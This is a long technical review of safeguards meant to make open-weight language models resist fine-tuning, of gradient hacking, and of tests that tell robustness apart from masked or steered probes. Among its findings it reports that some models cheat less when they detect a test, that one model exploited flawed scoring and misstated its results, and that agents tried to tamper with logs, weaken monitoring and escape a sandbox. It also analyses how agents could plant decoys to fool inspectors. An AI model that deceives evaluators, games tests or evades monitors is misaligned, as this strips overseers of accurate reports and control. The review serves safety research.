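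Continuous adversarial training, a newer approach, resembles the training that produced masked image classifiers. Developers compute a damaging change to the embeddings and train the model to behave well despite it. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by giving more weight to the examples the model handles worst. As with the image classifiers, the model's weights influence the attack used to train it, so something like catastrophic overfitting is possible. There seem to be no published measurements of the input loss surface of language models trained this way, so nobody knows whether it happens.

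### An inner loop and an outer loop

Once a model's weights are public, its refusals offer little protection, because a few steps of fine-tuning can remove them. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed releasing weights that are hard to fine-tune for a chosen harmful task but still useful for others.

Their method puts one training run inside another. The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task, as an attacker would. The outer loop then changes the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well:

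θ ← θ − η∇[L_desired(θ) − average of L_harmful(θₖ) over k = 1, …, K]

Here θₖ is the copy after k steps of fine-tuning, K is the number of inner steps, and η is the outer step size. The first term preserves performance on the useful task. The minus sign in front of the second term makes the outer loop raise the attacker's loss.

When a task has only two labels, a model could raise that loss by learning the task and always giving the wrong label. An attacker could easily undo this by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker correct for such reversals, so they did not improve the outer loop's objective.

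They tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short biographies with the gendered pronouns removed. The useful task was identifying a person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. An attacker who tried 50 fine-tuning settings did about as well on the blocked task as one who started from random weights. Sixteen simulated fine-tuning steps during training were enough, even though the attacker could take up to 1,000. An older method, which removes information about gender from the model without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect.

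Henderson and colleagues illustrate the result as a poor local optimum or saddle point where fine-tuning on the harmful task would likely get stuck. The illustration is an interpretation, and they did not measure the loss surface.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has thousands of times as many weights. Their method, TAR, was meant to block knowledge useful for making weapons. They measured this with WMDP, which consists of multiple-choice questions about related expert knowledge and on which guessing scores 25%. They first trained the model to map hazardous text to random representations, then ran 750 outer training steps against simulated attacks of up to 64 steps. Calculating how each starting weight affects the end of such an attack would take a great deal of computation, so TAR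 computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of outer loss mattered a great deal. When the outer loop maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the attacker's first few steps, but the loss stayed low in later steps. TAR instead maximizes entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. The goal was to "flatten the adversary's loss at a high value".

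The team measured this flat region, or plateau, in a 1,000-step attack on the biology safeguard. The attacker's loss never fell below 7, equivalent to a probability of about one in 1,100 for the correct token. The same attack succeeded in fewer than 20 steps on a model with an ordinary unlearning method, which tries to make a model forget chosen knowledge. Increasing the number of inner steps from 8 to 64 lengthened the plateau.

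TAR scored 28.1% on the biology questions before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. The original model scored 70.5%, and the best competing method averaged 61.3% after the attacks. The random representations alone gave 61.6%, so most of the protection came from the outer loop. TAR also lowered scores on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It helped less when the team used it to protect refusals instead of blocking knowledge. Attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

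TAR was less reliable against attacks unlike those in its inner loop, including some that used unfamiliar learning rates (step sizes) or trained only a small set of added weights. When the team added one missing type of attack to the inner loop, the biology score after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

### Dependence on the fine-tuning settings

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated published attacks on TAR and on RepNoise, which pushes a model's representations of harmful text towards random noise. The original tests of RepNoise had always used the fine-tuning data in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same fine-tuning.

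An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, reports the same sensitivity. At the same learning rate, the protection lasted for three passes through the data with one random seed but failed within one pass with another.

The results for TAR also depended on chance. Qi and colleagues ran three of the attacks from TAR's original evaluation five times each, and with each attack the model scored above 60% on the biology questions at least once. Two of these attacks had failed completely in the published results. Tamirisa and colleagues later found a bug that had limited their tests to data orders already used in TAR's training. Once they fixed it, the plateau still lasted 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but results varied after that.

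Qi and colleagues also examined how TAR stopped some attacks, and found that the gradients were enormous and the loss jumped in the first few steps of fine-tuning. They suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model. When fine-tuning began with smaller steps, the loss fell smoothly to zero and the attack recovered most of the knowledge every time. So the TAR model seems to start fine-tuning in a steep, narrow valley that ordinary steps overshoot. The plateau that Tamirisa and colleagues measured may be where the weights land after overshooting.

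Fine-tuning on data without hazardous biology restored much of the TAR-trained model's score on the biology questions, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise. Both methods therefore masked knowledge that remained in the model and could easily be recovered by changing the weights. TAR also damaged other abilities. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as what microbiology is.

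*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how the learning rate affects the number of training steps an attacker needs. At a rate of 0.000001, a TAR model scored only 30.7% on the biology questions after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it reached 60.9% after about 126 steps, and at ten times the rate, a similar score after about 66. At the highest rate, RepNoise lasted about 30 steps and circuit breakers, which were not designed to resist fine-tuning, lasted about 23, so the attack on TAR took two or three times as many steps as the attacks on the other two.

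### Curvature and plateaus

Rosati and colleagues consider three ways a defender could slow fine-tuning. The first is to trap the weights in a poor local minimum, as in the drawing of self-destructing models. They think this is unpromising because such minima are rare in deep networks, finding one is computationally intractable, and random noise can help an attacker escape. These are also reasons to doubt that a network could easily contain a decoy in weight space. The second is to start far from any harmful solution, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. The third is to increase the curvature of the loss.

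High curvature in one direction can slow progress in every other direction. Suppose the attacker's loss is

L = ½(1000u² + v²)

Gradient descent on u becomes unstable if the step size is above 0.002. With a step size of 0.001, u reaches zero in one step, but v moves 0.1% closer to zero with each step and takes about 2,300 steps to get 90% of the way there. If the 1000 were a 1, one step of size 1 would bring both to zero. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 1,000, is called the condition number.

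Rosati and colleagues raise the curvature without an outer loop. Their method, SpecDef, greatly magnifies some of the signals that pass through a layer, then adds a layer that shrinks them back, so the outputs don't change, as in the two-weight network with a = 10 and b = 0.2. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

Rosati and colleagues also argue that SpecDef slows optimizers that correct for curvature, because those corrections are only approximate. This weakens Conjecture's argument that better optimizers remove the protection bad scaling gives. However, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo SpecDef and a broad class of similar methods, using resources proportional to the size of the model. They therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse, not for stopping determined attackers.

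A high condition number doesn't always slow an attacker. In the example, if v is already zero, one step of size 0.001 completes the attack. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) therefore try to make the harmful gradients small as well. Their method, BECON, takes a trial step of length ρ down the harmful loss and penalizes the resulting drop in that loss, which is roughly ρ times the size of the gradient. If ρ is 0.1 and the gradient's size is 5, the drop is about 0.5.

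The first test simulated a company that fine-tunes models for customers, where a fifth of a customer's data was harmful. After fine-tuning, a model without a defence gave harmful replies to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening the loss alone to 10.4%, and doing both to 3.7%.

They also tested attackers who had the weights and fine-tuned only on harmful data. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after different numbers of passes through the data.

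| Method | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

By 100 passes, models from the three methods were almost equally harmful. Multiplying the learning rate by five had a similar effect, raising BECON's figure from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

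Slowing an attacker adds little cost when fine-tuning is cheap. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) took a different approach to tamper resistance, filtering the pretraining text, and tested it with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Those steps probably cost about $200, according to the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. At the same price per step, the 500 steps that TAR withstood in most of its developers' tests would cost about $10. These figures are for fairly small models, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.

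Attackers may not need fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns that simpler, gradient-free attacks can still reach harmful knowledge that a safeguard has left in the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that surviving fine-tuning is an incomplete test of tamper resistance.

### Comparison with gradient hacking

These safeguards show that an outer optimizer can find weights that slow gradient descent considerably, even in a model with billions of weights. But the safeguards only have to delay an attacker, whereas the gradient hackers that people tried to build by hand had to survive training and control its direction.

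The outer optimizer also has an advantage over a gradient hacker because it can run an attack, measure the result, return to the starting weights and adjust them, hundreds of times. It finishes before the real attack begins, so nothing disrupts the protection while it is being built. A gradient hacker would have only one training run, which would keep changing the hacker too.

Even with this advantage, the protection has lasted hundreds of steps in favourable conditions and tens in others. The models that Taylor and colleagues unlocked with a single demonstration had not been trained to resist fine-tuning. A model trained with a method like TAR might keep its skill hidden under the same test.

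An inspector would probably notice these methods, though, because the loss explodes or does not fall, or the model writes nonsense, during fine-tuning on material that an ordinary model learns within a few dozen steps. None of the methods leads fine-tuning to a convincing decoy. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing tamper resistance, monitors models throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which should make such behaviour easier to see.

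The protection also depends on information about the attacker. TAR worked best against the kinds of fine-tuning that its inner loop had simulated, and failed against some that differed only slightly. A network that prepared itself for inspection would likewise need information about the data, learning rate and number of steps the inspector planned to use.

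## What a network would need to steer probes without a designer

The engineer who builds a Gradient Slingshots decoy picks the picture, knows where the search starts, and writes a loss that rewards a path from that start to the picture. Without an engineer, training or the network's own activity would have to substitute for all three. There is very strong evidence that they could meet some of these requirements, and almost none that they could meet others.

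### Five requirements

The network needs room for the decoy alongside its ordinary task. It clearly has room in input space, since the face classifier held more than a thousand trapdoors. Room in weight space is less certain, because even safeguards that engineers optimized to resist fine-tuning only delayed it.

A network with room for a misleading loss landscape will develop one only if training rewards it or at least does not oppose it. Classifiers trained on FGSM show that this can happen when the probe is part of training. There is no comparable evidence for probes that developers run only on finished networks.

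A decoy also has to lie where the search will pass, so the weights must reflect where the probe starts and how it moves. Training examples can carry this information even if the network doesn't represent the probe. The FGSM-trained classifiers did not represent FGSM, but every attacked image they trained on was the endpoint of an FGSM step. Language models might also learn about probes from the detailed methods that researchers publish. But the weights that let a model reproduce the FGSM formula have no special connection to the slopes of its own loss. Neither training examples nor published methods would reveal an inspector's private choices, such as the random seed or the order of the fine-tuning data.

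The decoy must add almost nothing to the ordinary loss. Engineers have come close, with decoys that reduced accuracy so little that an inspector might overlook the change. But gradient descent responds to any added loss that affects the slopes, for as long as training continues. The engineers who redirected feature visualizations altered finished networks and then stopped, so their results are better evidence that such decoys exist than that one could survive a long training run.

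These four requirements apply to any misleading landscape. A network that creates one without a designer also needs a way to set its weights to serve its aim, and the evidence is weakest for this requirement. *towards deconfusing gradient hacking* describes the usual picture as an agent inside a network that "somehow" modifies the loss landscape. Nobody has explained how this would happen in ordinary training, not even in *Obstacles to gradient hacking*.

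### Awareness of testing and control of gradients

Leading language models now often recognize tests, which might seem to supply the missing step. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarizes tests that the institute ran on models before their release. In one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

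Awareness of a test can change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an internal audit in which an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of model behaviour and a judge scored each one. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the judge connected signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

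A much smaller study measured this more directly in a related model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

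In this experiment, Fable 5.2 had the same weights, and therefore the same loss landscape, with and without the extra line. The line only moved the model to a different point in input space. A model that detects a test and behaves well has changed its output at that point. To mislead a gradient search, it would also need the slopes around that point to lead the search in an unhelpful direction, but it can't control the slopes separately because the weights and the input determine them.

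Training offers no easier handle. During ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model doesn't write anything. It receives a fixed text and assigns a probability to each next token, so there is no fresh chain of thought in which to plan. Suppose it did plan, silently, to fail at a yes-or-no question so that the skill would stay hidden. Take one weight in the last layer, which multiplies an activation h. With the usual loss, its slope is

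(p − y)h

where p is the probability the model gives to "yes", and y is 1 because "yes" is correct. If h is 2 and the model answers well, with p = 0.9, the slope is −0.2. If it fails on purpose, with p = 0.1, the slope is −1.8. Gradient descent then pushes nine times as hard towards the correct answer. The model could avoid the push by setting h to zero, but this weight would then contribute nothing to the answer.

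Planning without written reasoning is becoming more plausible. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 paper by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that such reasoning improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. A future model might therefore work out quite a lot about its own training within a single pass. It would still have to affect the updates to billions of weights at once, through quantities like p and h, without an input that contains the values of those weights.

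Awareness matters more for searches conducted through conversation. If a model behaves well whenever a prompt looks artificial, an attacker model that sends only artificial prompts will find few failures, even if realistic prompts would produce many. This is masking in a loose sense, because the failures exist but the feedback doesn't lead the attacker to them. However, this masking doesn't require unusual gradients, and an inspector could get past it with more realistic prompts.

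In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour has another kind of influence, because its actions determine what it learns from. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that language models trained to resist reinforcement learning could do so. The models resisted through their choice of behaviour, not through the geometry of the loss landscape.

### Training on what the probe finds

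If the model cannot influence its gradients by thinking about them, something else has to shape the landscape. Training could do this if developers include a probe's results in the loss. The network's weights affect what the probe finds, so weakening the probe becomes one way to lower the loss. The degenerate minimum in FGSM training is the established example.

A small example shows why training might prefer weakening the probe to removing the fault. Let b be the strength of an unwanted behaviour that happens to help with the ordinary task, which goes best at b = 1. Let v, between 0 and 1, be the share of the behaviour that the probe detects. Developers add the probe's reading, bv, to the ordinary loss:

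L = (1 − b)² + bv

Both b and v start at 1. If training could not change v, b would settle at 0.5, a compromise between the task and the penalty. If training can change both, v reaches zero after about 120 steps of size 0.01. Meanwhile b falls to about 0.76, then climbs back to 1 once the probe has nothing left to detect, which leaves the behaviour at its original strength and the loss at zero.

Nothing in this example penalizes lowering v, which is the worst case. A probe that is hard to fool makes v harder to lower, so more of the improvement has to come from b. PGD improves on FGSM for roughly this reason. An attack computed on a different network, as in ensemble adversarial training, goes further because the network being trained has no control over v.

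This route selects for a low probe reading with the least harm to performance on the ordinary task. Every landscape in which the probe finds nothing gets the same loss, so training doesn't favour one decoy over another, and the likely result is masking. That would change if developers rewarded a reassuring finding instead of penalizing a worrying one. For example, training a network until a judge approved of its feature visualizations would select for harmless-looking pictures, which would be decoys if the features responded to something else. Even then, training would favour any picture the judge liked rather than a particular Dalmatian or penguin.

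Researchers have studied this route closely only for adversarial attacks on image classifiers. It could also operate when attackers and defenders train together, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-Red. A defender rewarded whenever an attack fails could earn that reward by becoming robust, or by sending replies that mislead the attacker as it learns.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Developers also train models on text that models wrote, use models to label or filter data, and repeatedly train a model on the best of its own attempts. These practices give a model some influence over its future training data even if no probe is involved.

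This is the most disputed point about gradient hacking. Conjecture argues that ordinary supervised training leaves no slack for a harmful circuit. A commenter on *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If gradient descent behaves roughly like Bayesian learning, as some researchers hypothesize, then suitable counterevidence can reverse anything a network has learned, and the network does not control which evidence it sees. The commenter concedes that this is an intuition, not a proof. Another participant doubts that training is so reversible, compares it to crystallization, and asks what loss would make a network unlearn modular addition once it had properly learned it.

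The opposing view is that a model with influence over its later training data doesn't need to shield itself from gradient descent, because gradient descent on that data would protect it. The Bayesian commenter accepts this and suggests how the effect might last. A model could acquire a backdoor during reinforcement learning, and supervised training might then fail to remove it unless somebody knew the trigger. The trigger would be somewhere in the training logs, but perhaps impractically hard to find. Others replied that this is exploration hacking, which deserves its own name, and one of them had tried to elicit it from a model without much success.

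Both sides can be right, because the first argument assumes fixed data, as Conjecture acknowledges, and the second does not. It is unclear how well a model could use its influence over the data. Even professionals who design training data cannot predict its effects precisely, and a model with partial control over the data would face the same problem. This unpredictability is a reason to doubt that current models could steer their training finely, but also a reason not to rule it out.

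Influencing a probe would take more than influencing behaviour. Suppose that developers repeatedly generate outputs, filter them, and train the next version on what passes. If outputs with some trait pass 1.1 times as often as the rest, and each version reproduces the mix it trained on, the odds of the trait grow by 10% per round, whether or not anyone intended the filter to favour it. A trait that starts in 1% of outputs reaches half of them after about 48 rounds.

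This would not favour a decoy for feature visualization, because the decoy affects only strange synthetic images. The network's normal outputs are the same with or without it, so the ratio is 1 and the decoy has no tendency to spread. Pachocki and colleagues find that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can give a model more control over its written reasoning. That makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor, even if nobody intends it, but it changes the model's behaviour and involves no misleading gradients.

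Selection alone therefore looks unlikely to produce more than masking by this route, and then only where the masking affects outputs that somebody filters. Deliberately chosen data could do more. Trapdoors in image classifiers and trapdoor words in DARCY came from labelled examples, with no loss term about gradients. A model that wrote or labelled another network's training data could in principle plant a decoy in the same way, or even plant one in its own next version if developers didn't notice the odd examples. Such decoys would be limited. Kaneko showed that labels cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, and the exact slopes of Gradient Slingshots came from a loss that ordinary examples don't supply.

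### AI agents that train models

An AI agent that writes training code could supply that loss too. It could do everything Bareeva and colleagues did, including looking up how the inspector's software draws its starting noise. None of the objections from gradient descent would apply, because the agent's own weights stay fixed while it works on another network. Like the outer optimizer in TAR, it could try a change, measure the effect and start again.

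AI agents already do a good deal of this work, so the opportunity exists today. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure covers research and development in general, so the share for training code could be higher or lower, and people may still review everything an agent writes on a project it leads.

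An agent could weaken a probe this way without any hidden aim. If it is told to raise a network's score on a robustness test that uses a weak attack, training on that attack may be the quickest way to do it. The agent would be selecting for the test score, but it would recreate the degenerate minimum. Agents do exploit weak tests. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a programming task with a flawed scoring system, the model exploited the flaws. In other tasks, its descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, which made the cheating harder to spot.

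Only a deliberate attempt by an agent would be steering in the full sense, because the agent would choose the decoy. Whether to call the result engineered or self-directed depends on which network the agent alters. An agent that plants a decoy in an unrelated classifier is acting as an engineer. If it prepares its own successor to pass inspection, the landscape serves the agent's ends, which is the closest to self-directed shaping that current methods would allow. Conjecture's 2023 post raised a similar possibility, that even a model with no influence over its own data might indirectly influence later models.

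There seem to be no published cases of an agent doing this. The main obstacle is that somebody might notice, and recent evidence on this is mixed. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do), 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to escape succeeded without setting off a monitor that saw only its actions, 凤凰网 reports. For earlier models it was under 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The version tested also had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, and a Gradient Slingshots attack would be fairly complicated, since it adds a second loss and a special sampling procedure to the training code. An agent that only changed some training examples would leave less evidence.

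OpenAI has seen its agents try to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to the same report. Their reasoning stayed transparent in these cases, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with that reasoning. Altering a log is much cruder than reshaping a loss landscape, but these attempts suggest that AI systems may be willing to interfere with oversight before they are able to do it subtly.

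### Chance

A misleading landscape might also arise by accident and persist because nothing removes it. Ordinary training barely constrains how a network responds to the synthetic images in a feature visualization, or to most meaningless strings of tokens, so some searches over these inputs will end in the wrong place by chance. Because nothing selects for where they end, the result is usually masking. A search may still end at a wrong picture, but one unrelated to what the inspector needs to know.

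Suppose that 1% of a network's units have misleading visualizations by chance. An inspector who looks at 10,000 units will see about 100 misleading visualizations, but if only one unit holds the dangerous feature, the chance that its visualization is misleading is 1%. Steering differs from chance because it puts the errors in the units that matter, such as the one with the dangerous feature.

Fine-tuning probes can also fail by accident. Redwood Research mentions unsuitable or scarce demonstrations as possible causes, and adds that training might not converge at all on models with deeply recurrent architectures, which feed their own activations back through the same layers many times. An inspector might mistake such a failure to converge for concealment.

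Accidental masking becomes more dangerous when developers respond to a failed inspection by training again. Suppose a training recipe produces a certain fault in 90% of runs, and a probe by chance misses 2% of the faulty networks. Then 10% of runs produce a sound network and 1.8% produce a masked one. If developers retrain until a network passes, about 15% of the networks they keep will have the fault. If the recipe always produces the fault, every network that passes is masked, and developers will find one after about 50 attempts on average.

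Here the selection comes from the developers' choice of network. No gradient flows through the probe, and no single network learns anything about it. The choice resembles a genetic algorithm because it accepts or rejects a network whole, and Conjecture considers genetic algorithms much easier to exploit than gradient descent. But choosing this way is a very weak form of optimization, since picking one network out of 50 supplies at most about six bits of information. That is enough to single out a kind of masking that appears in one run out of 50, but far too little to specify a picture of a penguin and a route to it.

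## Tests that separate robustness, masking and steering

When a search finds nothing, the inspector has to work out whether there was anything to find. People who attack image classifiers have faced this problem for years and have good tests for masking, but tests for steering are much less developed. Most are repurposed masking tests, and an engineer who knows about a test can often build a decoy that passes it.

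### Five symptoms of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one. The multi-step attack has the same information and more chances to use it, so it has probably got stuck at a local optimum.
- An attack that uses no gradients succeeds more often than one that does. An attacker who has the gradients can always ignore them, so having them should never weaken an attack.
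- An attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Such an attack could turn every image plain grey, which would leave the network nothing to classify.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient search finds none. Blind sampling is very inefficient in so many dimensions, and useful slopes should easily beat it.
- Raising the limit on changes does not raise the success rate. Every change that the smaller limit allowed is still available.

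These are signs of a failing search, and a steered search may show none of them. Random sampling would quickly expose the two-hill landscape, where about a third of the inputs are failures, but it would almost never find a rare failure among images.

Researchers still use the symptoms as a checklist, but not always carefully. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) reports that all 50 of its cases passed four such checks. One check requires the attack's loss to rise with the size limit, but the paper applies it to a curve showing the best result at each limit or any smaller one, which can't fall. When the attacks ran independently at each limit, 5 of 40 distinct cases failed this check.

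Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding has no useful slope. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep accuracy at 80% under a multi-step attack. But adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, so the developers' own results already showed the second symptom. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the encoding reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training had scored without the encoding.

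Here the design causes the masking, and anyone who reads the code can see where the slope disappears. Athalye and colleagues call such cases "obfuscated gradients", to distinguish them from cases where a network learns to break gradient descent, as the Inception v3 classifier did when trained on single-step attacks. Learned masking isn't visible in the code, so an inspector has to find it by experiment.

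Masking can arise without a defence or adversarial training. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), ordinary classifiers trained on voting data had gradients of exactly zero because the networks were so confident that numerical rounding turned their probabilities into 0 and 1. A modified loss avoided the problem. A zero gradient is therefore weak evidence of deliberate concealment, whether by a person or a network.

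### A worked diagnosis

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was a promising defence that needed no adversarial training. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and combines predictions from several layers of the network. The combining rule, CrossMax, is meant to keep a few overconfident layers from dominating the combined prediction.

The defence had unusually good evidence behind it. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced an image with a cat's features, which suggested that the gradients were informative. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

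Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first plotted the loss over a plane in input space. One axis pointed towards a known adversarial example, and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. The surface was covered in tall spikes. When they fixed the random noise, so that every calculation used the same values, most of the spikes vanished, although a significant local minimum remained. Averaging the loss over many random draws also produced a smoother surface, with small spikes left. Most of the roughness therefore came from the added noise, which an attack could average away.

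They then changed the attack one step at a time. The table gives the accuracy that remained, measured on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

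Removing CrossMax while computing the attack caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The resulting images also fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had been hiding adversarial examples more than preventing them.

The recognizable cat turned out to be weak evidence of robustness. Many robust networks have gradients that look like something to a person, but a network with such gradients may not be robust. This case is probably worth remembering when reading feature visualizations, because a clear picture often persuades people that a visualization worked.

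A defence's apparent failure needs checking as much as its apparent robustness. The first version of the re-evaluation was wrong because a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the rules allowed. The defence's creator found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

### Measuring masking

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of diagnosis into six automatic checks. Two examine the landscape before the attack starts. One asks whether the gradient is zero or impossible to compute, and the other whether the loss varies by 10% or more among points extremely close to the image. The remaining four examine the attack:

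- It passed through an adversarial example but returned a different, harmless image.
- It was still making progress when it stopped.
- It fooled a simplified stand-in for the network but not the network itself.
- It failed even with no limit on the size of the change.

Each check suggests how to fix the attack. One defence had reported 95% accuracy under attack, but the first check showed that rounding had made its gradients unusable. An attack that avoided the rounding cut accuracy to 1%. Another defence had reported 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD, but the attack was still improving at the tenth step. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero.

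Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none. A check that detects a problem doesn't prove that the classifier is weak either. They ran the checks on six published robust classifiers, and for each one the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images. These failures make the evaluations unreliable, but the classifiers may still be as robust as reported.

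Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for ways to measure how much masking a network has, rather than just detect it. The two measures that worked best were the cosine similarity between the directions of FGSM and PGD, and the similarity between successive stages of a PGD attack. A network that had collapsed during FGSM training was 73% accurate under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Its FGSM–PGD similarity was 0.07, compared with 0.70 for a network that had trained the same way without collapsing.

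But one ordinary, undefended network scored only 0.06, even though PGD fooled it every time. A low score shows that the slopes change direction quickly near the image, but not that they stop a multi-step search or that training made them do so. Gomes recommends first measuring a known robust network with the same architecture.

*Auto-ART* (2026) combines three signals: large gradients, a gap between attacks with and without gradients, and gradients that are sensitive to noise. It reports masking when at least two are present. Its developers chose the threshold for gradient size to reach a 92% detection rate on 12 known cases, so that rate is weak evidence of how well it would detect masking in new ones. The size signal also looks unreliable. Its threshold is 0.1, so it would flag one of the undefended networks that Gomes measured, which averaged 0.21, and miss a network whose gradients had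 rounded to zero.

Two simpler checks test whether the gradient carries any information. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced a defence's gradient with random noise and got comparable results, which suggests that the real gradient was useless. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the gradient with the slope found by moving a short distance each way and measuring the loss. This catches errors in the gradient calculation, but the result depends on the distance. In the two-hill landscape, the ripple 0.01 · sin(1000x) adds up to 10 to the slope. Moving 0.0001 each way gives almost the same misleading slope. Moving 0.01 each way limits the ripple's contribution to 1, because the ripple can change the score by at most 0.02 over a distance of 0.02. Comparing the slopes measured over short and long distances would therefore expose the ripple, but a smooth decoy, like the lower hill at x = 3, would pass at every distance.

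A well-behaved search isn't evidence of robustness either. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), PGD's loss can rise along very similar smooth curves in networks whose robustness differs substantially. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) run no attack and instead compute one input gradient per image to measure how well it lines up with the image's content. After calibration on networks whose order of robustness was already known, agreement reached 85%. This is a promising way to rank networks, but "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was not robust even though its gradients also matched what people see.

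### Planting something for the search to find

A more direct way to test a search is to give it a target that certainly exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* by replacing only the last layer of a classifier. They sample many slightly altered copies of one image, some well within the permitted size of change and some exactly at its limit, then train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example for the original image, and the earlier layers, where most masking would occur, are unchanged. If the attack can't find an adversarial example in this modified network, its failure on the original network is very weak evidence of robustness.

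Of 13 published defence evaluations, 11 failed the test. Stronger attacks have since broken all 13 defences. In one evaluation, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time, partly because a coding error let the network's behaviour drift during the attack. After the error was fixed and the attack was given more steps, it found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less. The original attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" passed the test only 60% of the time.

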